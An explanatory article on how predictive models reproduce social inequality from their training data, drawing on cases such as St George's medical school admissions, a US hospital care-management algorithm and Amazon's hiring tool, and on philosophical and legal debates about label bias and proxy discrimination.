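# How predictive models reproduce social inequality from their training data, and how learned biases become unwritten rules

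## How a model learns from past decisions

A predictive model, today nearly always a computer program, uses recorded facts about a case to produce an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will repay a loan or that a defendant on bail will commit another offence. Lenders, employers and courts use these estimates to decide who gets credit, an interview or release before trial. Developers usually build a model from records of earlier cases. They look for patterns that connect the facts on file about each person with what happened later or what an official decided, then apply those patterns to new people.

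On many fixed tasks, statistical formulas have predicted more accurately than experienced professionals. But records about people come from societies that have treated them unequally by race, sex and class, so a formula that closely fits those records may reproduce the unequal treatment. An early and unusually well documented example comes from a London medical school, where the arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand.

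### A program to copy a panel

In the 1980s St George's Hospital Medical School had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places. Staff read the written applications, interviewed about a quarter of the applicants and offered places to roughly 70% of those interviewed. They therefore rejected most applicants without meeting them. These figures come from *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988).

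Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, began writing a program in the 1970s to do this first sift. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened applicants and wrote rules to mimic them. He wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors, so that every applicant would face the same test. He kept adjusting the program until its results matched the panel's. In 1979 the school had the program and the human assessors grade the same applicants, and the results showed a 90 to 95% match. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

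The national application form had no question about race. The program inferred it from surname and place of birth, sorted applicants into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian", and marked down the second group. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost about three points on average for being women.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, has described on his blog how he found out. In November 1986 he saw a junior administrator, William Evans, entering applications on a computer that asked for each applicant's sex and ethnicity. Collier asked Evans to enter an applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. He then asked him to enter the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, and the score was 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans told him that the first version would get an interview and the second a rejection. The 18-point difference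 is the sum of the two penalties.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke had already published a paper that year on racial and sexual discrimination in selection for London medical schools, according to City St George's in *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke FRCPsych*. They then reported their own school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's Race Relations Act. In findings published on 25 February 1988, the Commission concluded that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or race. Four days later the government told Parliament in a written answer (Hansard, 1988) that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures. The school scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had rejected.

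### Features, labels, scores and thresholds

Franglen's program had the same basic parts as a modern model.

A feature is a piece of information about a person that a model uses as input. At St George's, the features included sex, surname and place of birth, along with academic details from the form. A label is the recorded outcome or decision that the model has to predict. Here the label was the panel's grading of each applicant. A close match with the label therefore showed only that the program reproduced the panel's grading, not that it could predict who would pass the examinations or make a good doctor.

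Training is the process of setting a model's internal numbers so that its output comes close to the labels. In the simplest models these numbers are weights, one for each feature, and the model adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x is a feature expressed as a number (for example, 1 for a non-European name and 0 for any other), and each w is the weight on that feature. If the weights are 15 for a non-European name and 3 for being a woman, a woman with a non-European name whose other details add up to 19 scores 19 + 15 + 3 = 37. This simplifies the real program a little, because the penalty for women averaged three points, which suggests that it varied between applicants.

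A threshold turns the score into a decision. In Collier's demonstration it lay somewhere between 19 and 37. Suppose it was 25, and everyone who scored below it got an interview. A woman with a non-European name whose other details came to 5 would score 23 and get an interview. If her other details came to 10, she would score 28 and be rejected, while a man with a European name and the same record would score well below 25 and get an interview. If they came to 30, both would be rejected. So a penalty on every member of a group changes the result only for people who would otherwise have cleared the threshold by less than the penalty. A school could therefore mark down all its non-European applicants, reject some of them solely because of the penalty, and still interview the strongest.

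### What software now does in Franglen's place

St George's differs from present-day machine learning in one large respect. A person studied the panel's choices and wrote the weights. In machine learning the developer supplies the past cases, chooses the general form of the model and a measure of error, and leaves the weights to an algorithm, which looks for the values that make the average error as small as possible:

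minimise over w: (1/n) × Σ loss(prediction for case i, label of case i)

Here n is the number of past cases, and the loss is a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. A typical algorithm starts with arbitrary weights. It then repeatedly computes predictions for some of the cases, measures the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

The training objective has no term that separates the panel's good reasons from its bad ones. If the panel marked down people with foreign names, a negative weight on foreign names brings the predictions closer to the labels, so training favors that weight whether or not the developer wants it or knows about it. Deleting the surname may not help, because other features can act as proxies for race.

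Franglen's handwritten rules from 1979 acquired their bias much as a modern model does. He did slowly, by hand, the fitting that software now does. The rules are a poorer guide to how easily such bias can be found. Franglen could open his program and read the penalty for a foreign name, whereas a large modern model may have billions of weights and no single one that corresponds to such a penalty. His defence also resembles modern ones. IEEE Spectrum reports that when an internal review noticed that the program gave weight to names and birthplaces, he assured the reviewers that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference.

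### Whether the program made things worse

Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program matched the panel, writing that it was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". Collier similarly reported that many members of staff were racist and sexist, and that the program replicated their decisions.

This is probably right, but the 90–95% figure is not enough to establish it. Lowry and Macpherson called it a correlation with the panel's gradings, whereas IEEE Spectrum reported that the program agreed with the panel in 90 to 95% of cases, which is a different measure. If it was a rate of agreement, the program and the panel disagreed about 5 to 10% of applicants, or 100 to 200 people in a year with 2,000. That is more than the 60 who may have been denied an interview because of the bias, so the program could have been somewhat harsher or milder on women and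 minorities than the panel and still have matched it this well. High agreement is also easier to reach when most applicants are rejected. A program that rejected everyone would have agreed with about three-quarters of the panel's decisions on whom to interview.

A better test compares the gap between groups under the panel with the gap under the program. For that one has to count.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

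About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, and St George's admitted a higher proportion of ethnic minority students than most London medical schools. Lowry and Macpherson found this more worrying than reassuring because of what it suggested about the other schools. They also pointed out that a group's share of the students means little unless its share of the applicants is known.

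The selection rate is a more useful figure. It is the number of people selected from a group divided by the number from that group who applied. Dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group gives the impact ratio. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and a lower ratio means a larger disparity. A disparity is a measured difference in outcomes, which may or may not be unfair.

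Nobody can calculate the impact ratio for St George's, because the national form did not record race. In an invented example, 400 of 2,000 applicants have non-European names and the school has 500 interviews to give. At equal rates, 100 of the 400 get an interview. If the program moves 20 of those interviews to other applicants, the rates become 80 out of 400 (20%) and 420 out of 1,600 (26.25%), and the impact ratio is 0.76. If it moves 60, the Commission's upper figure, the rates are 10% and 28.75% and the ratio is 0.35. Sixty people are only 3% of all applicants, but losing that many interviews can greatly reduce a small group's chance of getting one.

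Counting only the students who were finally admitted can also hide bias at an earlier stage. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, explained that the school had seen no problem because many of its minority students had entered through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places once examination results are known. Of the non-Caucasian students, 37% had entered this way, compared with 11% of Caucasian students. Good grades had brought in people whom the first sift would have kept out, so the final numbers concealed the program's effect at that stage.

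In 1978, four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. This threshold, known as the four-fifths rule, is part of the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if its effects are unequal and unjustified. An employer whose test falls below 0.8 has not automatically broken the law, and can defend the test by showing that it is related to the job.

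The guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called them unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), arguing that they press employers to make decisions by race. The opinion acknowledges that they were still in effect. In July the National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, planned to rescind them, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Whatever happens to the rule, researchers can still use the ratio as a convenient measure without taking a side on the law.

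The four-fifths ratio is still a crude measure. In a group of ten applicants, a single decision changes the selection rate by ten percentage points. A ratio above 0.8 also doesn't rule out discrimination. A three-point penalty for women might well have left their selection rate above four-fifths of the men's, though it would still have penalized them for being women. Collier's experiment detected the penalty directly by using two entries for the same applicant.

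### Four different claims

People cite St George's to support several claims about biased models. These claims need different evidence, and the case supports some much better than others.

Inheritance occurs when a model reproduces a bias held by the people or institutions that produced its data. St George's is a very clear example, because Franglen set out to reproduce the panel's judgements and the Commission could read the penalties in the code.

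A model amplifies a disparity when the disparity is larger in its output than in its training data. The published figures do not show that this happened at St George's. The program did make scoring more consistent, because it applied its penalties to every application it scored, while assessors differ from each other and from one day to the next. Whether that widened the overall gap depends on how the panel had been behaving. The only hint about the panel's behavior is Franglen's remark, "It used to be worse", when Collier confronted him.

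In a feedback loop, a model's outputs change the data later used to train it or a successor. The conditions for one existed from 1982, when the program was making all the first-round decisions. Any later version built from recent admissions records would have learned from the program's own choices, with no new human judgements to correct them. There is no record in the accounts of the school building such a version.

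The remaining claim is that a learned bias can become an unwritten rule and then escape scrutiny. An unwritten rule here is a stable pattern in a model's treatment of cases, one that nobody stated or approved as a rule. St George's fits this claim only in part. Franglen wrote the penalties into the program's code, but applicants could not learn from any admissions policy that a foreign name would count against them. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and the Commission criticised those who did for failing to report the bias.

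Accounts differ on who at the school knew that the program discriminated. According to Younge, the school said it had been unaware of the racial element and that nobody had raised it in reviews of the program. Collier writes that a senior committee examined the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. He also cites a confidential internal memo about Evans, the administrator, who had complained in 1984 that the program discriminated. Evans's line manager told him to keep the matter confidential, and the school kept using the program to screen applicants for two more years.

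## What makes training data biased

The gradings at St George's were biased because the assessors marked people down for their names and their sex. Data can also be biased even when everyone who collected it was careful and fair. The term "biased data" covers four separate problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Four kinds of bias

Historical bias is inequality that exists in the world and that the data record accurately. Researchers often use a dataset from the 1994 US census. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31% of the men and 11% of the women in it earned more than $50,000 a year. Even if every figure in the dataset is correct, a model trained on it to predict high incomes will pick out far more men.

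Label bias is a gap between the recorded label and the thing it stands for, where the gap differs by group. If Y is the true quantity and Y′ is the recorded label, the labels are biased between groups A and B when

average of (Y′ − Y) in group A ≠ average of (Y′ − Y) in group B

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the law professor Deborah Hellman (2020) gives the example of an employer who trains a model on managers' performance reviews. If the managers take five points off women's scores only, the model learns to predict that women will do worse work. Taking five points off everyone's scores would also make the reviews wrong, but equally wrong for men and women. Arrest records are similarly biased as a measure of crime wherever the police watch one group more closely than others.

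Selective labels occur when an outcome is known only for people whom an earlier decision-maker selected. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that defendant would have offended if released. Li, Goel and Ash (2022) faced this problem in *Data-Centric Factors in Algorithmic Fairness*, for which they assembled about 1.5 million criminal cases from Wisconsin courts to predict who would reoffend within two years of judgment. A defendant who spends 22 of those 24 months in jail has only two months to reoffend. The researchers treated the outcome as missing when the sentence was longer than 180 days, so the judges' sentences helped determine which cases a model could learn from.

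A group is under-represented when it makes up a smaller share of the training data than of the people the model will be used on. In Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of about 16,600 clinical photographs of skin conditions, 14% of the images show very dark skin. That share would be about right for a model used in a clinic where 14% of patients have very dark skin, but far too low for one used in a clinic in Lagos, where the proportion is much higher.

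Whether data is biased depends on how people use it. Hospital bills can perfectly record what a patient's care cost, but they are a biased label for how ill the patient was if spending on equally ill patients differs by group. Much of the American health care industry has used them to measure illness.

### Accurate at the wrong task

American hospitals and insurers run care management programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so they use software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores,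 the label it predicted and the patients' later health, a level of access that outside researchers seldom have to a commercial model.

The data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. All were insured and received primary care through one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, using age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. Its developers excluded race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the program. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the case went to their doctor, who considered whether to enroll them.

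The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score reflected need equally well in both groups, those patients should have been equally ill on average:

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

Here R is the risk score, H is a measure of health in the year the score covers, and E is the average. The two sides differed widely. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses is an imperfect measure of health, since people who seldom see a doctor collect fewer of them. But physical measurements also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anemia than White patients with the same score.

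The team then repeated the comparison with cost in place of health, and Black and White patients roughly matched. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A score is calibrated across groups when the same score corresponds to the same average outcome in each group. The algorithm was well calibrated for cost, the label its developers had trained it to predict.

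The algorithm could predict cost accurately but misjudge illness because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. They had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference partly to poverty, since even insured people may lack transport or time off work. They also point to discrimination and mistrust, and cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. Whatever the causes, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to generate the same costs and therefore get the same score.

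To measure the effect on selection, the team simulated what would happen without this gap. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from just below it until the patients on both sides were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients above it from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because the simulation used the patients' recorded conditions and made swaps in only one direction, it shows the size of the disparity but does not predict what a model with a better label would do.

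To test that in a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label, and evaluated them on the third of the data they had held back. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
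|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model identified. The new model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones.

The developers' choice of cost was defensible, because the programs exist partly to save money and insurers already hold complete records of what they pay. A count of chronic conditions isn't ideal either, because a hospital would most like to know how much each patient would benefit from the extra help. Using either label means assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

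Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference the study found was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than its White patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost, without changing the features or the training process. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

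Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, treats choosing the wrong outcome to predict as a separate problem from inaccurate data. The distinction is reasonable, since the bills may all have been correct. But the training data still had label bias, because the hospital used cost as a measure of need, and cost understated need more for Black patients than for White patients. A developer who checked only how well the model predicted cost would not have detected this bias.

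### Missing people and wrong labels

Under-representation became a popular explanation for biased models largely because of research on face analysis. In the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify people as male or female from photographs. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru could not see the companies' training data, so they could not prove that under-representation caused the errors. But they showed that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one standard collection of test photographs and 86% of another.

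In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' programs and found that each company had cut its error rate for darker-skinned women by more than 17 percentage points. Those programs guess a person's sex, whereas face recognition matches one photograph with another. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms. Many of them wrongly matched photographs of different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data matter. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed hardly any gap.

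Comparisons like these can't isolate the effect of missing data, because programs from different companies differ in many other ways. Ceccon and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They took seven public datasets on subjects such as income, credit, crime and medical images, and deliberately damaged the training data. They then trained ordinary models on the damaged data and tested them on data they had left alone. Their main measure counts only people who truly belong in the favorable class, such as borrowers who are good credit risks or patients who have a disease that needs attention:

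gap = share the model identifies in the advantaged group − share it identifies in the disadvantaged group

To create under-representation, the researchers removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To create label bias, they kept the group in and changed some of its favorable labels to unfavorable ones. These are the average gaps over ten runs for five of their eight comparisons:

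| Dataset and groups compared | Undamaged data | Group removed entirely | One-fifth of favorable labels changed | All favorable labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, by race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

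In the income data, mislabeling a fifth of the high-earning women did as much harm as leaving out every woman. Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group barely changed the gap in any of the eight comparisons, and removing the whole group increased it by a statistically significant amount in only two. A likely reason is that much of what predicts a high income for men also predicts it for women, so a model can learn the pattern from men alone, whereas it learns a false pattern from wrong labels.

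The harm from wrong labels also depended on a third kind of data bias, the presence of proxies. Ceccon and colleagues measured it by training a second model to predict each person's group from the other features. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.93 for sex in the income data and over 0.99 for sex in the X-rays, but just under 0.7 for race in the reoffending and employment data. In those two datasets, even changing every favorable label did not significantly widen the gap. When the other features barely reveal a person's group, wrong labels lower the predictions for everyone, so the two groups' predictions stay closer together.

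Ceccon and colleagues also tested the biases in combination. With a fifth of the favorable labels wrong, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training produced a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons than including it did. They conclude that adding people to a dataset without checking their labels can harm those people. The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of wrong labels alone, because most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

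Under-representation can still do harm. Removing people with very dark skin from the skin data made the model significantly worse for them relative to lighter-skinned people when the measure was instead the difference in overall accuracy between groups, though only by about four percentage points. This dataset is also the one most like the photographs in *Gender Shades*. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. When good data on a disadvantaged group are scarce, they recommend saving the data for testing, which is how Buolamwini and Gebru used their parliamentary photographs.

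Unlike most developers, the researchers knew which labels they had changed and could test the models against the originals. A developer usually tests a model on data from the same source as the training data. If the managers took five points off women's scores in both the training and test reviews, a model that does the same will look accurate.

Collecting more of the same data doesn't solve this problem, because it reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose individual reviews vary by about ten points at random. The average of 100 women's reviews will be within about one point of the managers' usual rating for women, and the average of 10,000 will be within about a tenth of a point. Both averages will still be five points too low.

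Li and colleagues' results on the Wisconsin cases fit this reasoning. A larger training set did not necessarily make their model fairer when the process that produced the data stayed the same. Balancing the groups' sizes and reoffending rates did not necessarily reduce racial disparities either. Several of their changes to the data altered the fairness measures while accuracy stayed about the same, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the changes in fairness.

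### An accurate record of an unjust world

Training data can carry historical bias even without label bias, selective labels or under-representation. Suppose the labels measure the right thing equally well for everyone, every outcome is known, and every group appears in the right proportion. In an invented city, schools in one district have had half the funding of those in another for decades. An employer tests 100 applicants from each district with an exam that measures bookkeeping skill perfectly. Sixty from the better-funded district pass and 30 from the other, so the impact ratio is 0.5. Better data cannot remove this historical bias because the data are already accurate.

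Whether such data counts as biased depends partly on the definition. An international standard that Ceccon and colleagues cite defines data bias as data properties that make a system perform better or worse for different groups. The bookkeeping exam performs equally well for both districts, so it is not biased by that definition. Eidelson separates forces that bias the data from forces that bias the facts. He argues that accurate predictions must differ between groups in an unjust society, because otherwise either the algorithm would be distorted or the supposed disadvantage would not be real. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers alone may not be enough to distinguish biased data from biased facts.

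The choice of word doesn't settle the moral question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* frames it as whether people who use data owe others anything beyond accuracy and good representation. Fairness sometimes seems to require ignoring real differences. Airports, for example, screen every passenger's bags, although some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden.

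Hellman argues that there is a further duty, and her argument has four steps.

1. Injustice changes the facts about people. A woman whose partner has abused her, whom Hellman calls Amy, really is more likely to die in the coming year than a similar woman who has not suffered abuse.
2. Someone who treats a victim worse because of an injustice or its direct effects, and so adds to the harm, compounds that injustice. A life insurer does this if it charges Amy more because of the abuse.
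3. The fact that an action would compound an injustice is a moral reason against it. Other reasons can outweigh it.
4. Models base predictions on whatever correlates with the outcome, and many of those correlations exist because of past injustice.

If all four steps are correct, people who act on accurate predictions will often have a moral reason to hold back, and making the predictions more accurate will not remove that reason.

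The second step is the most open to dispute, because it depends on how closely someone must be involved in an injustice to compound it. Amy's insurer uses the abuse itself to set her price, but most cases are less direct. In Hellman's example, Aliyah went to an unjustly underfunded school, and an employer turns her down because she lacks skills. The employer may know nothing about the school. Hellman still holds the employer partly responsible for deepening the injustice, because it chose the hiring criteria and their weights, but she holds the state more responsible. She admits that her definition is rough.

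Changing the features may not help. In another of Hellman's cases, a lender knows that discrimination has held down the incomes of Black applicants, so it drops income from its model and uses credit history, health and marital status instead. But the discrimination that lowered an applicant's salary may also have damaged his credit and health, and made him less likely to marry. Hellman accepts that machine learning could find predictors that owe less to past injustice, but she thinks developers would have to look for them deliberately.

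Hellman agrees that decision-makers are not responsible for the past. The insurer did not abuse Amy, and the lender did not set anyone's wages. She treats duties to compensate victims as a separate matter. But her principle concerns what the insurer does now, when it decides whether the abuse will also cost Amy money.

This is a good answer to the charge that Hellman blames people for what others did, but it is less convincing about who should pay. An insurer that charges Amy the average price takes on her extra risk, and if it spreads the cost over its other customers, they may leave for a competitor. Hellman recognizes this and suggests that the law may have to bind all insurers at once. According to a 2015 survey she cites, 42 US states had banned at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence. For employers and lenders, she concedes that the principle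 may matter only for applicants who fall just short of what the job or loan requires.

Decision-makers also seldom know why a correlation exists. Hellman replies that they should act on the best evidence they have, and that the more likely it is that injustice caused the correlation, the stronger their reason not to rely on it.

Eidelson also thinks accurate predictions can be objectionable, but his objection rests on their consequences rather than on the history of each person's disadvantage. When opportunities are divided by race or sex, employers come to treat those visible traits as signs of ability, and people who expect to be turned away have less reason to acquire skills. Selecting the most qualified people can reproduce that pattern even if the selector makes no mistakes. On this view, a lender need not establish whether discrimination caused a particular applicant's low income. But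 Amy's complaint against her insurer would then depend on abuse falling mainly on women, whereas for Hellman it would be just as strong if men suffered abuse equally often.

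## When a neutral feature stands in for a protected one

A common response to biased data is to delete the protected trait, such as race or sex. Computer scientists call this blindness, or fairness through unawareness. Two of the cases above suggest that it may achieve little. The form applicants sent to St George's didn't ask about race, and the developers of the hospital algorithm left race out of its inputs. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, reports that few researchers favor blindness, because a model can in effect recreate the missing trait from the other features.

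Regulators have been attracted to the idea of excluding close proxies along with protected traits. Xiang (2022) describes a rule that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed, under which housing algorithms that used neither would have been protected from disparate impact claims. The department dropped the language on algorithms from the final rule.

### A gap that survives deletion

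Suppose a lender has two equally qualified groups of applicants, A and B, of equal size. Its loan officers approved 70% of group A and 40% of group B. A developer trains a model on those decisions but removes the group label, leaving only the district where each applicant lives. District 1 is home to 80% of group B and 20% of group A, and everyone else lives in district 2. The officers ignored the district, so each group's approval rate was the same in both districts.

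The model's best estimate for each district is the share of its applicants whom the officers approved:

district 1: 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.46

district 2: 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64

Averaging these scores over the people in each group gives:

group A: 0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.604

group B: 0.8 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.496

About 11 points of the 30-point gap survive, although the district had nothing to do with anyone's qualifications. When the groups are the same size and the districts are too, as here, the result follows a simple formula:

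surviving gap = original gap × (share of B in district 1 − share of A in district 1)²

Here that is 0.30 × 0.6², or 0.108. The difference in shares is squared because it affects both how far apart the two districts' scores are and how unevenly the groups are spread between them. The gap would be zero if the groups were spread evenly, and the full 30 points if they lived entirely apart.

Deleting the group feature also changes who is penalized. A member of group A in district 1 now scores 0.46, while a member of group B in district 2 scores 0.64. The model penalizes people for their address, which the officers never did.

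Adding more features restores more of the gap. Suppose each new feature, like the district, applies to 80% of group B and 20% of group A, and that the features are unrelated within each group. A person with the first two features has a 94% chance of belonging to group B, compared with 80% for someone known only to live in district 1. The model therefore scores that person at 0.42, close to the officers' 40% approval rate for group B.

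| Number of such features | Surviving gap, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 5 | 24 |
| 10 | 28 |

Real features overlap, so a second one usually adds less than this, but real datasets may have hundreds of features. *Learning to Discriminate* (Davies and Douglas, 2020) discusses the limiting case in criminal sentencing, called the perfect proxy problem, where withholding race from a model does not weaken the link between race and the model's risk scores. Some datasets already come close. A second model could identify a patient's sex almost perfectly from the chest X-rays that Ceccon and colleagues used.

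A model may be able to infer a trait without using it. If the officers had approved 55% of each group, the district would reveal just as much about an applicant's group, but the model would score both districts at 0.55. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction for European Union law, with one test for "proxy capacity" and another for "proxy use".

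Deleting the district as well would only shift the problem to other features. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), the American law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz argue that a model without the obvious proxies will find less obvious ones. They expect this wherever the law forbids using a trait that helps predict the outcome and no other available data measure the same thing more directly.

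One remedy Prince and Schwarcz suggest is to put the protected trait back into the training data. If the lending model is trained with the group included, it gives the district no weight, because the district adds no information once the group is known. The developer can then score everyone as if they belonged to the same average group, which gives all applicants 0.55 and removes the gap. The gap closes completely only because the groups are equally qualified and the officers ignored the district. The lender must also hold the group data that a blind approach would delete, which is why Prince and Schwarcz think the law might allow or even require firms to collect it.

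### Amazon's hiring tool

The best-known case of a model finding substitutes for sex comes from Amazon. Dastin (2018) reported it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, the company built programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognize some 50,000 terms from résumés, mostly from men, that Amazon had received over ten years.

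By 2015 the company had realized that its ratings of applicants for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models gave lower ratings to résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. They gave little weight to common skills such as writing computer code, as one would expect, since a term on nearly every résumé can't help tell applicants apart. But they gave more weight to verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

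Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but according to Dastin's sources, the models might still sort people in other discriminatory ways. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017.

The case is good evidence that a model can pick up substitutes for sex, but the source of the bias is less clear. Dastin did not report whether the models ever had an applicant's sex as an input, or exactly which outcome Amazon trained them to predict. So the penalty may have come from biased hiring decisions, the shortage of women in the data, or both. The models also often recommended unqualified people, and by the end their results were almost random, so some of the weight they gave particular words may have been noise. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

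### What makes a feature a proxy

Most people would probably agree that "women's" stood in for sex on those résumés. It is harder to say whether "executed" did. Men used the word more often, but nearly every feature is at least slightly more common in one group than another, and excluding all such features would leave a model with little information for making predictions.

Gabbrielle Johnson, a philosopher at Claremont McKenna College, calls the question of what makes something a proxy "the hard proxy problem", in a 2025 paper of that name. It is separate from the practical problem of how to stop a model from using proxies. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, sorts the existing answers to the hard problem into three families and tests them on two invented cases.

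In the first case, which Hellman adapts from Prince and Schwarcz, the law forbids life insurers to use genetic information. (The actual federal ban covers health insurers and employers, and state laws on life insurance vary.) An insurer's model has no genetic test results, but when setting prices, it uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease.

The second case is unintentional redlining. Redlining was the practice of refusing to serve areas where most residents were Black. According to Prince and Schwarcz, many American banks and insurers used it in the mid-20th century to keep discriminating after the law forbade them to consider race openly. In Hellman's version, a bank with no intent to discriminate trains a model without data on race. The model uses zip codes to predict who will repay a loan, and the bank turns away a disproportionate number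 of Black and Latino applicants.

**Statistical accounts.** Prince and Schwarcz hold that a neutral practice is proxy discrimination when it is useful at least partly because it disadvantages a protected group. Their test is to add the protected trait to the model and see whether the suspected proxy still predicts anything. In the insurance case, membership of the support group would probably add little once the insurer knows an applicant's genes, so membership is a proxy for genetic risk. The district in the lending example also adds little once the model includes the protected trait, so it is a proxy too.

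The test can also indicate that a feature isn't a proxy for a protected trait, even when the two are strongly correlated. In Prince and Schwarcz's original example, the Facebook group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to testing for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Its members would be disproportionately Black. But membership predicts insurance claims because of the members' genes, and it would predict them about as well if the model also included everyone's race. Prince and Schwarcz conclude that membership is a proxy for genetic information and probably not for race.

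Unintentional redlining is a problem for this account because zip codes are related to wealth and income as well as race. Suppose that among both Black and White borrowers, 90% repay in a rich zip code and 80% in a poor one. A bank that knew everyone's race would still find zip code useful for predicting repayment, so zip code would pass the test. Hellman concludes that this result is wrong.

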